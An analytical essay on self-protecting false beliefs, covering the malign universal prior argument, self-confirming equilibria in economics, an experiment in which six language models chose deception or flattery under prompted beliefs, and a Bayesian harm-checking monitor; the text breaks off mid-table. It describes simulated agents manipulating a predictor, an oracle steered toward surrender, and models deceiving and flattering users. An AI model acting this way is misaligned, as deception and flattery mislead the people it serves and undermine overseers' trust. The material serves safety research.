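The simulated agents live inside a computer program, and no computer can calculate the universal prior. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist therefore questions how the agents could search for people who use it. They could find only people who use a computable substitute. A sensible substitute would give little weight to slow programs, because they take too long to run, and a program that contains a whole civilisation is extremely slow. So the agents can influence the universal prior but cannot predict how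 anyone uses it, while the methods whose use they can predict would give them almost no weight.

The second part of the objection is that to simulate someone who is running the agents' own program, the agents would have to simulate themselves, and each layer of simulation would run more slowly than the one above. They would find that the output they hoped to control had already appeared in their distant past.

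A commenter answers that people often influence processes they can't reproduce. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signs of competence the officials look for and adjust her advice, without building a copy of the government. In the same way, the simulated agents could reason approximately about people who use approximations of the prior. The commenter grants that a predictor that made perfect use of its computing power would be safe, because no agent inside one of its hypotheses could predict better, but real predictors aren't that efficient.

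Nostalgebraist isn't sure that the approximation is harmless. In fluid dynamics, a theory that ignores viscosity can give badly wrong answers even when the viscosity is tiny, because a thin layer of fluid next to a wing changes the flow around the whole wing. An argument that assumes simulated agents know the prior exactly might fail in a similar way when they know it only approximately. Neither side has a worked model to show which comparison is right.

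Xu also considers penalising slow programs. The *speed prior* adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that has to evolve a civilisation before it can predict anything loses weight. Xu thinks this may help, but he cites an argument by the researcher Evan Hubinger that even a fast program might contain harmful optimisation. Searching for a method that works can be a fast way to solve a problem, and a quick search won't always find a quick method. Another remedy is to let very precise historical data determine which version of the prior to use. Simulators who can't reproduce that history don't know which version to aim at, so they lose the 20 to 30 bits they gained by ignoring universes whose version doesn't favour them. They could still save about 10 bits by concentrating on important decisions.

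### Can they find the output?

Michael Cohen, who has worked on agents like AIXI, objects that the simulated agents can't tell which events in their universe become output. In his version, a Turing machine runs their universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants can't see the output. With two work tapes, one input tape, a binary alphabet and ten internal states, the machine can be in 80 situations. In each it may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. That makes $3^{80}$ possible output rules, or about $10^{38}$, all equally likely as far as the inhabitants can tell, so a landmark that looks special to them is no more likely than anything else to affect the output.

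Christiano replies that the inhabitants don't need to guess correctly, because only their chances relative to those of the true program matter. The true program also needs an output rule, and a very particular one. A machine needs many extra instructions to read the magnetic state of a hard drive on a moving planet. Christiano expects that, among the rules that produce anything coherent, far more read from something a determined civilisation could control, such as the most energetic event in its history or a pattern of matter the size of a star, than from one camera on Earth. The inhabitants can also write to many such places at once. If they make the attempt with a probability of only 1%, to save resources, they lose 7 bits.

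Cohen isn't persuaded. He says the inhabitants in this story act on a wild guess at every step, while sensible agents would decide they couldn't influence the output and get on with their lives. Christiano thinks it's worthwhile for a civilisation with vast resources to use a tiny fraction of them for a tiny chance of influence. The discussion clarified that both sides would need to compare two fractions of all output rules, but it produced no estimate of either.

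Cohen also objects that the inhabitants would have a reason not to make the final false prediction, even at an important moment. They assume that their universe keeps running because its output has matched the user's data, so a false output could end it. Presumably, far more of them would want their universe to continue than would want to sacrifice it for a single chance of influence elsewhere. A threat that the agent obeys does not carry this risk, because it never produces a false output on-policy.

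### Refusing to give in

One commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that an agent could treat simulators as people sometimes treat blackmailers, by making it known that they never pay. The simulators run their simulations only because they expect to gain influence. If the agent would ignore them, they have no reason to start, and the agent has no reason to believe in them. On this view, the problem is less with the universal prior than with the agent's decision theory.

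Another commenter objects that the agent can't identify these hypotheses as threats from someone. To the agent, they're "just beliefs about the way the world is." The agent may have a black-box model that suddenly predicts terrible results for most of the available actions. To reason about who might be threatening it, and what they would do if it refused, the agent first needs a model of the situation, and that model comes from the same prior.

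Both commenters have a point, because whether refusal works depends on why a program predicts punishment. If the inhabitants of a simulated universe would punish only an agent that responds to punishment, then a known policy of refusal changes their program's output, and the program stops being a forbidding hypothesis. AIXI can't adopt such a policy, because it always chooses the action with the highest expected reward in the mixture. Refusal also has no effect on a forbidding hypothesis in which no one is trying to gain by the threat. Leike and Hutter's program, for example, outputs reward 0 after a deviation whatever the agent is known to do.

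Xu mentions a collective form of refusal. If every civilisation concludes that the universal prior is malign and declines to use it, there is nobody to influence, so there is no reason to try. This fails if some civilisation doesn't see the danger, or has so much computing power that it starts using a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone thinks of the idea.

### When the belief in simulators might be right

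Wyeth originally rejected the argument on the grounds that the universal prior is good reasoning. If the prior gives simulators a high probability, then perhaps we should too, and an agent that takes their wishes into account is making no mistake, since a forbidding hypothesis can be true.

The universal prior's treatment of its own existence changed Wyeth's mind. Anyone who makes predictions about our universe is part of it, and we know that we are physical things that think. The prior doesn't include this knowledge. It assigns a low probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors rather than a random cloud of dust, so it favors hypotheses that explain the coincidence. Wyeth compares this to an argument for the existence of God. It seems unlikely that you would be a conscious being and not a rock, so perhaps a conscious creator wanted you to exist, and you would want to find out what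 he wants in case he punishes you. We can dismiss this argument more easily than an agent using the prior can, because we don't start with the same low probability.

David Matolcsi has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the universal prior. Humanity asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether its president will approve, ten years from now, of going to war with an alien civilisation, and whether the president will approve of giving in to the aliens' demands. War is the better choice by any normal calculation. But the oracle reasons that someone may have created many low-compute simulations of this moment, and that it is probably in one of them. It estimates that most such simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours and would arrange for the president to approve of surrender, so it predicts that the president will approve of surrender. If humanity surrenders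 as a result, nobody ever sees how the war would have gone.

The oracle and the humans may each be reasoning well from their own position. A farmer whose family the aliens enslave can argue that he is probably real, because nobody would bother to simulate him in detail to fool an oracle, even though from the oracle's point of view he is probably simulated.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities, when humanity wants to know how much good each choice would do. A decision in the real universe may affect far more than the same decision in a small simulation. Suppose there are 1,000 simulations for every real case, but the real decision affects a million times as much as each simulated one. The real case then counts for 1,000 times as much as all the simulations together, so the simulators' wishes hardly matter.

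Someone who cares about what happens in the world can give that answer, but AIXI maximizes only its own reward, which ranges from 0 to 1 whether the environment is real or simulated. If AIXI assigns a 99.9% probability to being in a simulation, the rewards that the simulators control get 99.9% of the weight in its expected reward.

### Hypotheses about the agent's own observations

In a review posted below Xu's exposition, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy traces the problem to the form of the hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses are about its own actions and observations, and she calls such an agent *cartesian*. Each hypothesis about the physical world therefore needs a *bridge rule*, which specifies how events in that world become the agent's observations. The bridge rule has to locate the camera, and it accounts for much of the true program's length. Malign hypotheses gain their advantage because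 they can specify the bridge rule in fewer bits.

Kosoy illustrates this with a story. A being of great intelligence wakes up in a chalk circle, surrounded by wizards who have summoned it to save their world. It soon understands the world's laws and finds nothing in them that suggests a simulation, but it keeps wondering why it is itself and not a milkmaid from a nearby village. The simulation hypothesis explains this very well, because simulators would have had a reason to concentrate on the one being whose decisions matter. The being ends up serving the simulators it has inferred instead of the wizards.

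She concludes that any agent would be at risk, even without the universal prior, if it prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses around its own observations, and is intelligent enough to reason about which civilisations might exist. Her argument is informal. A formal treatment would need a theory for agents whose true environment is too complex to be among their hypotheses, and the universal prior avoids that difficulty only by assuming unlimited computing power.

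Her proposed repair is *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Infra-Bayesianism, which she helped develop, is a theory of agents that doesn't assume realizability, and its hypotheses may leave part of the world unspecified. In the physicalist version, hypotheses describe the physical universe and the computations in it without a privileged observer, so they need no bridge rules. The true hypothesis then consists mainly of the laws of physics. Kosoy asks what a malign hypothesis could explain about those laws that the true one doesn't. She claims only that malign hypotheses would lose their "astronomical" advantage, not that they would vanish. Safety methods that act only above a certain level of confidence could then manage them.

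According to one reply, removing the bridge rules is probably not enough. Such methods fail once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the belief, so the true hypothesis has to come within about 30 bits of them. The reply argues that a decision-theoretic change is also needed, because the simulated agents would still benefit from concentrating on important decisions. Kosoy suspects that a theorem would guarantee that a physicalist agent and its user reach the same beliefs about their shared universe, but says she has neither a proof nor an exact statement of it.

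Physicalism might also lower the prior probability of threats that nobody designed. In AIXI's framework, a program receives the agent's actions directly, so a clause that punishes any deviation from "always do nothing" takes very few bits. A hypothesis about the physical universe would presumably have to specify which object is the agent before it could attach a punishment to that object's actions. Nobody has worked out how many bits this would add. When the threat is true, as it is for a robot near a cliff, the extra bits would make the agent slower to believe it.

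## Superstition and self-confirming beliefs in economics

Economists have found that false beliefs can prevent their own correction, even in models with no universal prior and no one designing the hypotheses. The shopkeepers, employees and witnesses in these models are wrong about what would happen if they did something they never do.

### A shop that abandons the better price

A shop that doesn't know its customers' demand learns about a price only by charging it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated the shop as a gambler choosing between two slot machine levers with unknown odds. He found that even a shop following the best possible policy has a positive probability of settling on the worse price forever.

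In a small version of this problem with invented numbers, a shop earns 0.5 per customer at its familiar price. A new price earns 1 per sale, and either 70% or 30% of customers would buy at it. The shop starts with even odds on the two hypotheses. Each sale at the new price multiplies the odds of the 70% hypothesis by 7/3, and each refusal divides them by 7/3, so the odds depend only on how many more refusals than sales there have been. The best policy is to return to the familiar price when that difference reaches a certain size.

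Suppose the new price is good, and let $x$ be the probability that refusals ever outnumber purchases by one. The next customer refuses with probability 0.3, which gives refusals that lead immediately. If he buys instead, refusals must gain two on purchases, which happens with probability $x^2$. So $x=0.3+0.7x^2$, and the relevant solution is $3/7$. The probability that refusals ever lead by $d$ is then $(3/7)^d$.

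| Discount factor | Lead of refusals at which the shop gives up | Chance of abandoning the better price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.27% |

A shop with a discount factor of 0.9 gives up while it still assigns a probability of about 16% to the true hypothesis. That probability never changes afterwards, and the shop loses 0.2 per customer for as long as it trades.

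The shop formed this belief through bad luck, but a hypothesis that predicts disaster for testing it can start with enough weight to prevent even the first trial. The shop is also less likely to make the error if it is patient, because one more trial costs at most the profit on one customer, while a good price would pay off for years. Patience never makes the error impossible, though. Learning can be harder when customers act strategically. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* finds that a seller facing such customers often does best to post prices that reveal nothing useful.

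### Beliefs that experience confirms

When a model includes several people, each has to predict what the others would do. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* distinguishes passive learning, which comes from seeing the consequences of what we do, from active learning, which requires trying something different. In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a stable outcome for people who learn only passively, called a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Everyone's action is the best one given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while people act this way but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently.

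Suppose an employee knows a better way to do her job. If she keeps quiet, she and her manager each get 1. If she proposes the change, they each get 2 if the manager accepts it and 0 if he refuses. The manager would accept, since 2 is better than 0. But the employee thinks he would refuse with a probability of 0.6, so she expects only 0.8 from speaking up and keeps quiet. Every day goes as she expected, and she never learns that he would have accepted. By the formula for a choice between two options, she keeps quiet whenever she thinks the probability of refusal is above (2 − 1)/2, or one half.

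In a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard notion of a stable outcome in game theory, each person's action is the best reply to what the others would really do, including after a deviation. The employee's silence does not meet this requirement, because she would speak up if she knew how her manager would really respond.

A patient employee might propose the change once to find out. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) uses a law from ancient Babylon to examine whether self-confirming beliefs can survive such experiments.

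### Trial by river

The second law in the code of Hammurabi requires an accused man to leap into the river. If he sinks, his accuser takes his house. If he escapes unhurt, he takes the accuser's house and the accuser is put to death. Some translations limit the law to accusations of sorcery. The law makes sense only if the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. *Steady State Learning and the Code of Hammurabi*, an earlier version of the paper, asks why a ruler whose subjects would believe that needed such an elaborate procedure. He could have told them that lightning strikes criminals, and he would have needed no judges or witnesses.

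Fudenberg and Levine model the law as a game. A suspect decides whether to commit a crime. If he does, a witness either accuses him truthfully or falsely accuses an innocent person, such as an enemy. The accused is thrown into the river and drowns with probability $p$, whether guilty or not. If the accused survives, the witness is punished. Let $P$ be the loss from punishment, for either the suspect or the witness, $B_1$ the suspect's gain from the crime, and $B_2$ the witness's gain from a false accusation. Both gains are smaller than $pP$.

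Take $p=0.5$, $P=100$, $B_1=20$ and $B_2=10$. The superstitious witness knows how often the guilty drown, but believes that the innocent never do.

| The witness accuses | What he expects | What he would get on average |
|---|---|---|
| the guilty man | −50 | −50 |
| an innocent man | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 − 50 = −40 |

So the witness tells the truth, although lying would give him 10 more. A suspect who expects a truthful witness gets 20 − 50 = −30 from a crime and 0 from staying honest, so he doesn't commit one. The witness's false belief deters the suspect even though the suspect knows the river's real danger and is right about what witnesses do.

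The belief is a forbidding hypothesis. It is correct about truthful accusations and predicts certain punishment for false ones.

### Which superstitions survive experiments

To find out whether such a belief lasts, Fudenberg and Levine imagine large populations of suspects and witnesses. Each person plays the game many times with random partners, sees only the outcomes of his own games, and is eventually replaced by a newcomer. Newcomers believe the superstition but aren't certain of it, and they update by Bayes' rule. They maximise their discounted lifetime payoffs, so they experiment whenever the expected value of what they would learn outweighs the payoff they expect to lose. Fudenberg and Levine then let lifetimes become infinitely long and, after that, let the discount factor approach 1. They call an outcome that remains after both steps *patiently stable*.

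The lightning superstition fails this test. A young person can commit a crime in any round, so he tries a few, finds that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and keeps committing crimes. The two economists had already proved in 1993 that every patiently stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which rules out outcomes that people stick to only because they are wrong about what would happen if they deviated.

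The river superstition can survive because witnesses have little to gain from testing it. Young suspects commit some crimes, but truthful witnesses accuse them, so they learn that crime doesn't pay and stop as they grow older. A witness can lie only after someone else has committed a crime. If crimes are rare, he seldom gets the chance, so learning the truth about the river would be of little use to him.

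Suppose that the witness in the table gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the river ignores guilt. The expected value of a lie is then 0.1 × (−40) + 0.9 × (−90) = −85, which is 35 less than the value of telling the truth. Assume, in favor of testing, that one lie would settle the question. With a probability of 0.1, he would learn that he can gain 10 by lying at every later accusation, so each later accusation adds 1 to the expected value of the test. He should lie only if he expects more than 35 later accusations, after discounting.

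With a discount factor of 0.99, a witness who made an accusation every round could count on 99 later accusations, so he would run the test. A witness who sees a crime once in 100 rounds can count on only about one later accusation, so he won't run it.

If the crime rate stayed the same, more patience would change the witness's mind. With a discount factor of 0.9999, he could expect about 100 later accusations. In the model, however, crime becomes rarer as lives become longer, because suspects experiment mainly when young and youth is a smaller share of a longer life. The theory lengthens lives before it increases patience, so the chance to lie becomes rare enough to discourage even a very patient witness.

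### Two steps from ordinary play

The two superstitions differ in how many deviations from normal behavior it takes to refute them. A suspect can refute the lightning belief by deviating once himself, but refuting the river belief takes a crime by one person and then a lie by another.

Fudenberg and Levine capture this distance with *subgame-confirmed equilibrium*. The outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, and what follows any single deviation must be at least a self-confirming equilibrium. Beliefs about what happens two or more deviations away may be false. Their main theorem is that in games where each player moves at most once and sees all earlier moves, every such outcome is patiently stable for some prior, given technical conditions on ties and randomisation.

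A game with three players shows how one player's false belief about a later move can hurt everyone. The players move in order, and each can drop, which ends the game, or pass. If all three pass, everyone gets 2. Otherwise the player who drops gets 1 and the others get 0. Suppose the third player would pass, but the second believes the third would drop and so plans to drop first. The first player knows this and drops immediately. He holds no false belief and has nothing to gain from an experiment. The others never move, so the second player's belief is never tested. As a result, the first player gets 1 instead of 2, and the others get 0 instead of 2.

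The river also makes superstition possible, because it puts an uncertain event after the lie, and the witness can therefore hold a false belief about what happens if he lies. Fudenberg and Levine compare this with a version of the game in which the court punishes whomever the witness names and never punishes the witness. There he knows before he acts that a lie is certain to earn him 10, so he lies whenever he gets the chance, and crime is worthwhile.

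A society in which everyone commits crimes and lies about them is also patiently stable, so the theorem does not imply that superstition must prevail. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the honest outcome can last by choosing priors strong enough that a limited number of observations can't shift them far. The witness's prior in the example could be weaker, because he expects to have so little use for the knowledge.

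Outside events can also produce enough experiments to destroy the superstition. If some fixed fraction of people commit crimes whatever they believe, sufficiently patient witnesses will start to lie and discover the truth. But for any level of patience, the superstition survives if the crime rate is below some threshold, which falls towards zero as patience increases. The model also fails if the witness can create his own opportunities, for example by committing a murder and blaming a stranger. But a witness who keeps coming forward soon stops being believed, and Fudenberg and Levine give the example of a diner who constantly finds severed fingers in her chilli.

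In reality, people who drown don't play again, so the paper treats its players as families or gangs, who remember what happened to their members. This matters when comparing them with an agent such as AIXI. With a dogmatic prior, the agent keeps to a policy because it believes that deviating would lead to hell. One deviation would refute this belief, as it would the lightning belief, but the agent won't deviate however patient it is. A player struck by lightning loses only one round, which matters little to a patient player, whereas hell lasts as long as the reward the agent hopes to gain. Patience therefore leads an agent to test a nearby threat only if it expects to recover from the test.

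### When the truth has no weight

The suspects and witnesses give the truth some probability, however small. But people often reason with a model that leaves out the truth, so realizability fails. Economists call such a model *misspecified*.

The beliefs of a misspecified learner settle on the hypotheses that fit the data best. The usual measure of misfit is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average extra log loss per observation from using a hypothesis instead of the truth. If the learner takes action $a$ in a fraction $\pi(a)$ of cases, $Q(\cdot\mid a)$ is the true distribution of outcomes and $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)$ is the distribution under hypothesis $\theta$, the best-fitting hypotheses are

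$$\Theta(\pi)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_a \pi(a)\,D\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

An action that the learner never takes has $\pi(a)=0$ and drops out of the sum, so a hypothesis can be arbitrarily wrong about that action without fitting the data any worse. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016, the learner's actions are optimal given a belief in the hypotheses that best fit the data those actions produce. In *Which misspecifications persist?* (2023), Fudenberg and Lanzani define a self-confirming equilibrium as the special case in which some hypothesis on the list matches the observed data exactly.

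One of their examples is a worker who thinks that a progressive income tax takes the same percentage of every pound. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tax on an income of $z$ thousand pounds is $z^2/200$ thousand, and that she dislikes the effort of earning it as much as losing that amount again. She would do best to earn 50 thousand, which leaves her 25 thousand after subtracting tax and effort. But at an income of 66.7 thousand, she pays a third in tax and assumes that the next pound would also be taxed at a third, when the rate on it is actually two thirds. Given her belief, 66.7 thousand seems the best income, so she keeps working too much and is left with 22.2 thousand.

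Under her model, an income of 50 is worth 20.8 instead of 25. That difference is enough to deter her from working less, even though the model predicts no disaster if she does. Her tax bill is always what she expects, so this is also a self-confirming equilibrium. If her income varied from year to year, no single percentage would fit all her bills. She would settle on the one that fitted best and attribute the remaining differences to chance, which is a Berk–Nash equilibrium but not a self-confirming one.

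### What displaces a false model

In Fudenberg and Lanzani's theory, each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Occasionally a few people adopt a broader model, which can displace the old one only if it explains the existing data better. In a self-confirming equilibrium the old model already fits that data, so no broader model can displace it. A colleague who suspects that the worker's tax is progressive can't show this from tax bills that are all for the same income. If incomes vary, the progressive model fits better, and it spreads because its users work less and get higher payoffs.

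However, a model that fits better doesn't always lead to better actions. If the rival model is also wrong, its users may overcorrect, earn less than everyone else and disappear, leaving the old model in place. Dropping a whole assumption may change people's behaviour when a small change to the model doesn't, but in other cases it causes them to overcorrect.

A rival model can also win even if its users earn less, because they may try an action that others never take, and everyone sees the results. Users of the old model then discover a better action without giving up their model. In the theory, this can happen only if the old model already rates some unused action as equal to the current one, so a belief that makes the current action strictly best rules it out. None of these results covers people who test a belief by accident.

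An agent can adopt a false model even when her initial model allows for the truth. Ba (2025), in the *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"*, studies an agent who holds two models and switches when one has predicted the data sufficiently better than the other. In one application, a reader chooses among news outlets that lean left, lean right or stay neutral. The truth is neutral, and her first model allows for this, but she is almost certain that the left is right, so she reads the left-leaning outlet. Its reports support the left less often than she expects. A false model predicts those reports exactly, and she switches to it with a probability that approaches 1 as her initial conviction approaches certainty. She then ends up reading one of the partisan outlets permanently.

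Ba also considers an agent that judges each model by whichever of its hypotheses fits best in hindsight. A rival model with enough hypotheses will then eventually displace even a perfectly accurate one, because the rival can fit the noise. An agent that abandons models easily may escape a false belief, but it will also discard accurate models.

### Language models and the risk of getting caught

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Berk–Nash equilibrium to large language models, along with a looser version that allows for behaviour that never settles down. They argue that deception and flattery can be rational responses to a wrong model of the world.

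Xu and colleagues describe an agent that can be honest, for a payoff of 10, or try to deceive, for a payoff of 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is caught. If the agent thinks the risk of getting caught is $\theta$, it expects $100-200\theta$ from deceiving, so it deceives whenever $\theta$ is below 0.45. The agent considers only risks within some interval. Xu and colleagues assume that the true risk is above 0.45, which makes honesty the better choice.

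If the whole interval lies below 0.45, the agent deceives forever. It gets caught repeatedly, but the evidence can push its estimate only to the top of the interval. With an interval from 0 to 0.1, it still expects 80 from the next attempt. Unlike with a forbidding hypothesis, the data contradict the belief every time the agent acts on it. The belief survives because the agent considers no hypothesis that fits the data better.

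If the whole interval lies above 0.45, the agent is always honest and never sees evidence about deception. It would behave the same way even if the true risk were zero. If the interval includes values on both sides of 0.45, the agent can stay honest because it happens to be pessimistic and gathers no evidence. An optimistic belief would fit an honest agent's data equally well, so Xu and colleagues call this alignment brittle.

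To test the theory, they had six language models play a game with these payoffs: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They set the true risk to 11 values from 0 to 1. Three system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a task, described an overconfident agent with risks of up to 0.1, a pessimistic one with risks of at least 0.9, and a conflicted one with risks from 0.1 to 0.6. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the model saw only the last ten results. Ten runs of each combination gave 1,980 runs and 99,000 choices.

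All six models behaved much as predicted. Under the overconfident prompt, they deceived nearly 100% of the time, even as the true risk approached 1. Under the pessimistic prompt, they almost never deceived, even when the risk was 0. Under the conflicted prompt, they deceived less as the risk rose, but often kept deceiving after it passed 0.45.

### Learned beliefs or supplied ones

Xu and colleagues supplied these intervals in the prompt, so the models did not learn them from experience. They defend this by citing theoretical work that treats learning from a prompt as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the prompt serves as the model's current belief. But a system prompt is also an instruction, and developers train these models to follow instructions.

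In the overconfident runs where the true risk is 1, the evidence is ten failures in ten attempts. If the risk were 0.1, the chance of this would be one in ten billion. A Bayesian who had given even a billionth of its belief to certain failure would now favour that hypothesis over a risk of 0.1 by about 10 to 1. The same models avoided deception when a prompt stated that the risk was high, so they can represent a high risk. The overconfident prompt therefore probably overrode the evidence. If so, an operator's false statement about a risk can outweigh what a model observes, but we learn little from this about which beliefs models acquire in training.

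The pessimistic runs can't distinguish the theory from obedience to the prompt, because a model that believes deception is dangerous and a model that just does what the prompt implies will both stay honest and collect no evidence.

The short record may also explain why the model did not settle on honesty in the conflicted runs. If the true risk is 0.5, ten attempts will include four or fewer failures 38% of the time, so even a careful learner relying on that sample would often put the risk below 0.45. And after ten honest steps the record contains no attempts at deception, so a model that had learned to be honest can no longer see the evidence it learned from.

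The data matter more in their other experiment. A model chooses between flattering a user who has made a factual error and answering honestly, and the researchers set the probability that each answer wins approval. In the theory, the agent assumes that if flattery wins approval with probability $\theta$, honesty wins it with probability $1-\theta$. Suppose the true figures are 0.6 for flattery and 0.9 for honesty. An agent that always flatters sees 60% approval, concludes that honesty would get 40%, and never tries honesty. If the true figures are 0.3 and 0.4, each answer wins approval less than half the time, so the agent expects the other to do better and keeps switching.

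The six models showed both patterns over a grid of 100 pairs of probabilities. They often stuck with flattery when approval was likely for both answers, and they switched most often when it was unlikely for both. But an agent with no model of its users could produce the same results by repeating an answer that won approval and changing one that didn't.

A closer test of learned beliefs would be based on Rothschild's shop. The true risk would be low, but a model could start without being told anything about it, get caught several times by bad luck, and then keep playing with the full record in view. If it never took the risk again, it would be keeping a belief it had learned from its own experience.

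Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should design an agent's beliefs so that unsafe actions never look worthwhile, instead of relying on rewards and penalties. This would deliberately install a forbidding hypothesis. The forbidden action in their game is deception, so the designers want the agent never to learn that it could get away with deceiving. But the same pessimism about a harmless action would be equally hard to unlearn, and the agent's experience would not reveal the mistake to its designers.

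## A safety check that heeds the most alarming plausible theory

To install a pessimistic belief, designers must know in advance which actions are unsafe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that doesn't require this knowledge. Before the agent acts, the check finds the highest probability of harm that the proposed action has under any of the hypotheses that the evidence leaves plausible, and rejects the action if that probability is too high. A hypothesis with a probability of only 0.1% can therefore block an action by itself, whereas an agent that maximises expected value would weight that hypothesis's predictions by 0.1%.

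The paper compares this to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the correct member is outvoted. Following the most worried member may be needlessly cautious, but it never underestimates the risk. Since some members are more credible than others, posterior weight determines who sits on the committee.

### Which hypotheses count as plausible

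Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight, heaviest first, and add up the weights going down the list. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its own weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total, including itself. Suppose four hypotheses have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The first three pass, and the last fails because 0.01 is less than 5% of 1. If $S_\alpha$ is the set that passes and $p_\nu$ is the probability of harm from the proposed action under hypothesis $\nu$, the check rejects the action whenever

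$$\max_{\nu\in S_\alpha}p_\nu>C,$$

where $C$ is the highest risk the designers accept. Let $C$ be 0.1, and suppose the third hypothesis gives a harm probability of 0.5 and the others 0.001. The mixture puts the risk at about 0.046 and would allow the action, but the check rejects it.

The paper also has a simpler rule for independent data, where every observation is a fresh draw from the same distribution. It picks the hypothesis $\tilde\nu$ with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and compares that hypothesis's harm probability with $C$. With enough such data, the true hypothesis $\mu$ ends up with more weight than any other, provided that it has positive prior weight and that no two hypotheses predict the same distribution of data. From then on,

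$$w(\mu)\,p_{\tilde\nu}\;\ge\;w(\tilde\nu)\,p_{\tilde\nu}\;\ge\;w(\mu)\,p_\mu,$$

where $w$ now stands for posterior weight. Dividing by $w(\mu)$ shows that the true risk is no higher than the one the rule reports. The theorem doesn't say how much data this takes, and before that point the rule can fail. If the truth has weight 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.9, and a rival has weight 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.2, the products are 0.09 and 0.18, so the rule reports 0.2.

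### The bound for an agent's own data

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its data are not independent, and the truth may never take the lead. But its weight is unlikely to collapse. If $w$ is the truth's current weight, Bayes' rule turns $1/w$ into $\xi(e)/(w\,\mu(e))$ after an observation $e$. The expected value of this, when $\mu$ generates the observation, is at most

$$\sum_e \mu(e)\,\frac{\xi(e)}{w\,\mu(e)}=\frac1w\sum_e\xi(e)\le\frac1w .$$

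So $1/w$ doesn't grow on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a positive quantity with this property has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. The truth's weight therefore has at least a $1-\delta$ chance of never falling below $\delta$ times its prior weight.

If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in $S_\alpha$ forever, so the highest harm probability in the set is never below the true harm probability. For a prior weight of 0.02 and $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.001.

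If the truth has no prior weight, no $\alpha$ is small enough. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a reasoner that considers only two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. Each hypothesis repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to having all the weight, though both are wrong. With independent data, the weight at least goes to the hypotheses that predict the data best, but a hypothesis can predict the data well and still be wrong about harm.

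In practice, the designers need to know roughly how much weight the truth has, not just that the weight is positive, before they can choose $\alpha$. Under a universal prior, a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits has a weight of about $2^{-1000}$, and $\alpha$ would have to be even smaller.

### The exploding bandit

The paper tests these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features count towards the reward. A lever's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each pull adds random noise. The agent knows each lever's features but not the list, so it starts with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, one for each possible list. It favours levers that it expects to give high rewards, but if a single reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends.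 Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate cases where the goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the check rejects every lever. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared the two rules with a check that uses the mixture's average risk and with one that uses the true hypothesis, which an agent wouldn't normally know.

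| Check | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis | Almost none at a low $C$, many at $C=0.1$ | Generally higher than with the mixture |
| Mixture | None at a low $C$, many at a higher $C$ | Generally lower than with the true hypothesis |
| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Many | Higher, until early explosions cut it |
| Plausible set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Low |
| Largest product | Few | Low |

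Even the cheating check is dangerous at $C=0.1$, because 25 pulls, each with a 10% risk, lead to an explosion 93% of the time. With $\alpha$ near 0, the plausible-set check rejects almost everything, even at the higher values of $C$. With middling values of $\alpha$, it performs much like the mixture, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions. So on this task, heeding the most alarming hypothesis has no clear advantage over averaging.

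The researchers also measured how often the check's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. This happened more often than the theorem guarantees, though the theorem guarantees nothing here once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/1,024. For large $\alpha$, the good overall rate came from the less dangerous levers, and the check usually underestimated the risk of levers whose true risk was 50%.

The experiment provides little evidence about forbidding hypotheses. All the levers depend on the same hidden list, so when the agent pulls a safe lever, it usually learns something about the levers that the check has rejected. But no permitted action can test what a forbidding hypothesis predicts about the rejected actions.

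### A veto without evidence

Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual route or one of several shortcuts. Every route actually carries a 0.01% risk of serious harm per trip. A forbidding hypothesis assigns the same risk to the usual route but predicts that any shortcut is sure to cause serious harm. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.02, the forbidding hypothesis has a thousandth of that, or 0.00002, and other hypotheses share the rest. The designers set $C$ to 1% and want the bound to hold with 95% probability, so they choose an $\alpha$ of 0.0009, just below the limit of 0.001.

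| | Before any trips | After many trips on the usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the truth | 0.02 | 0.999 |
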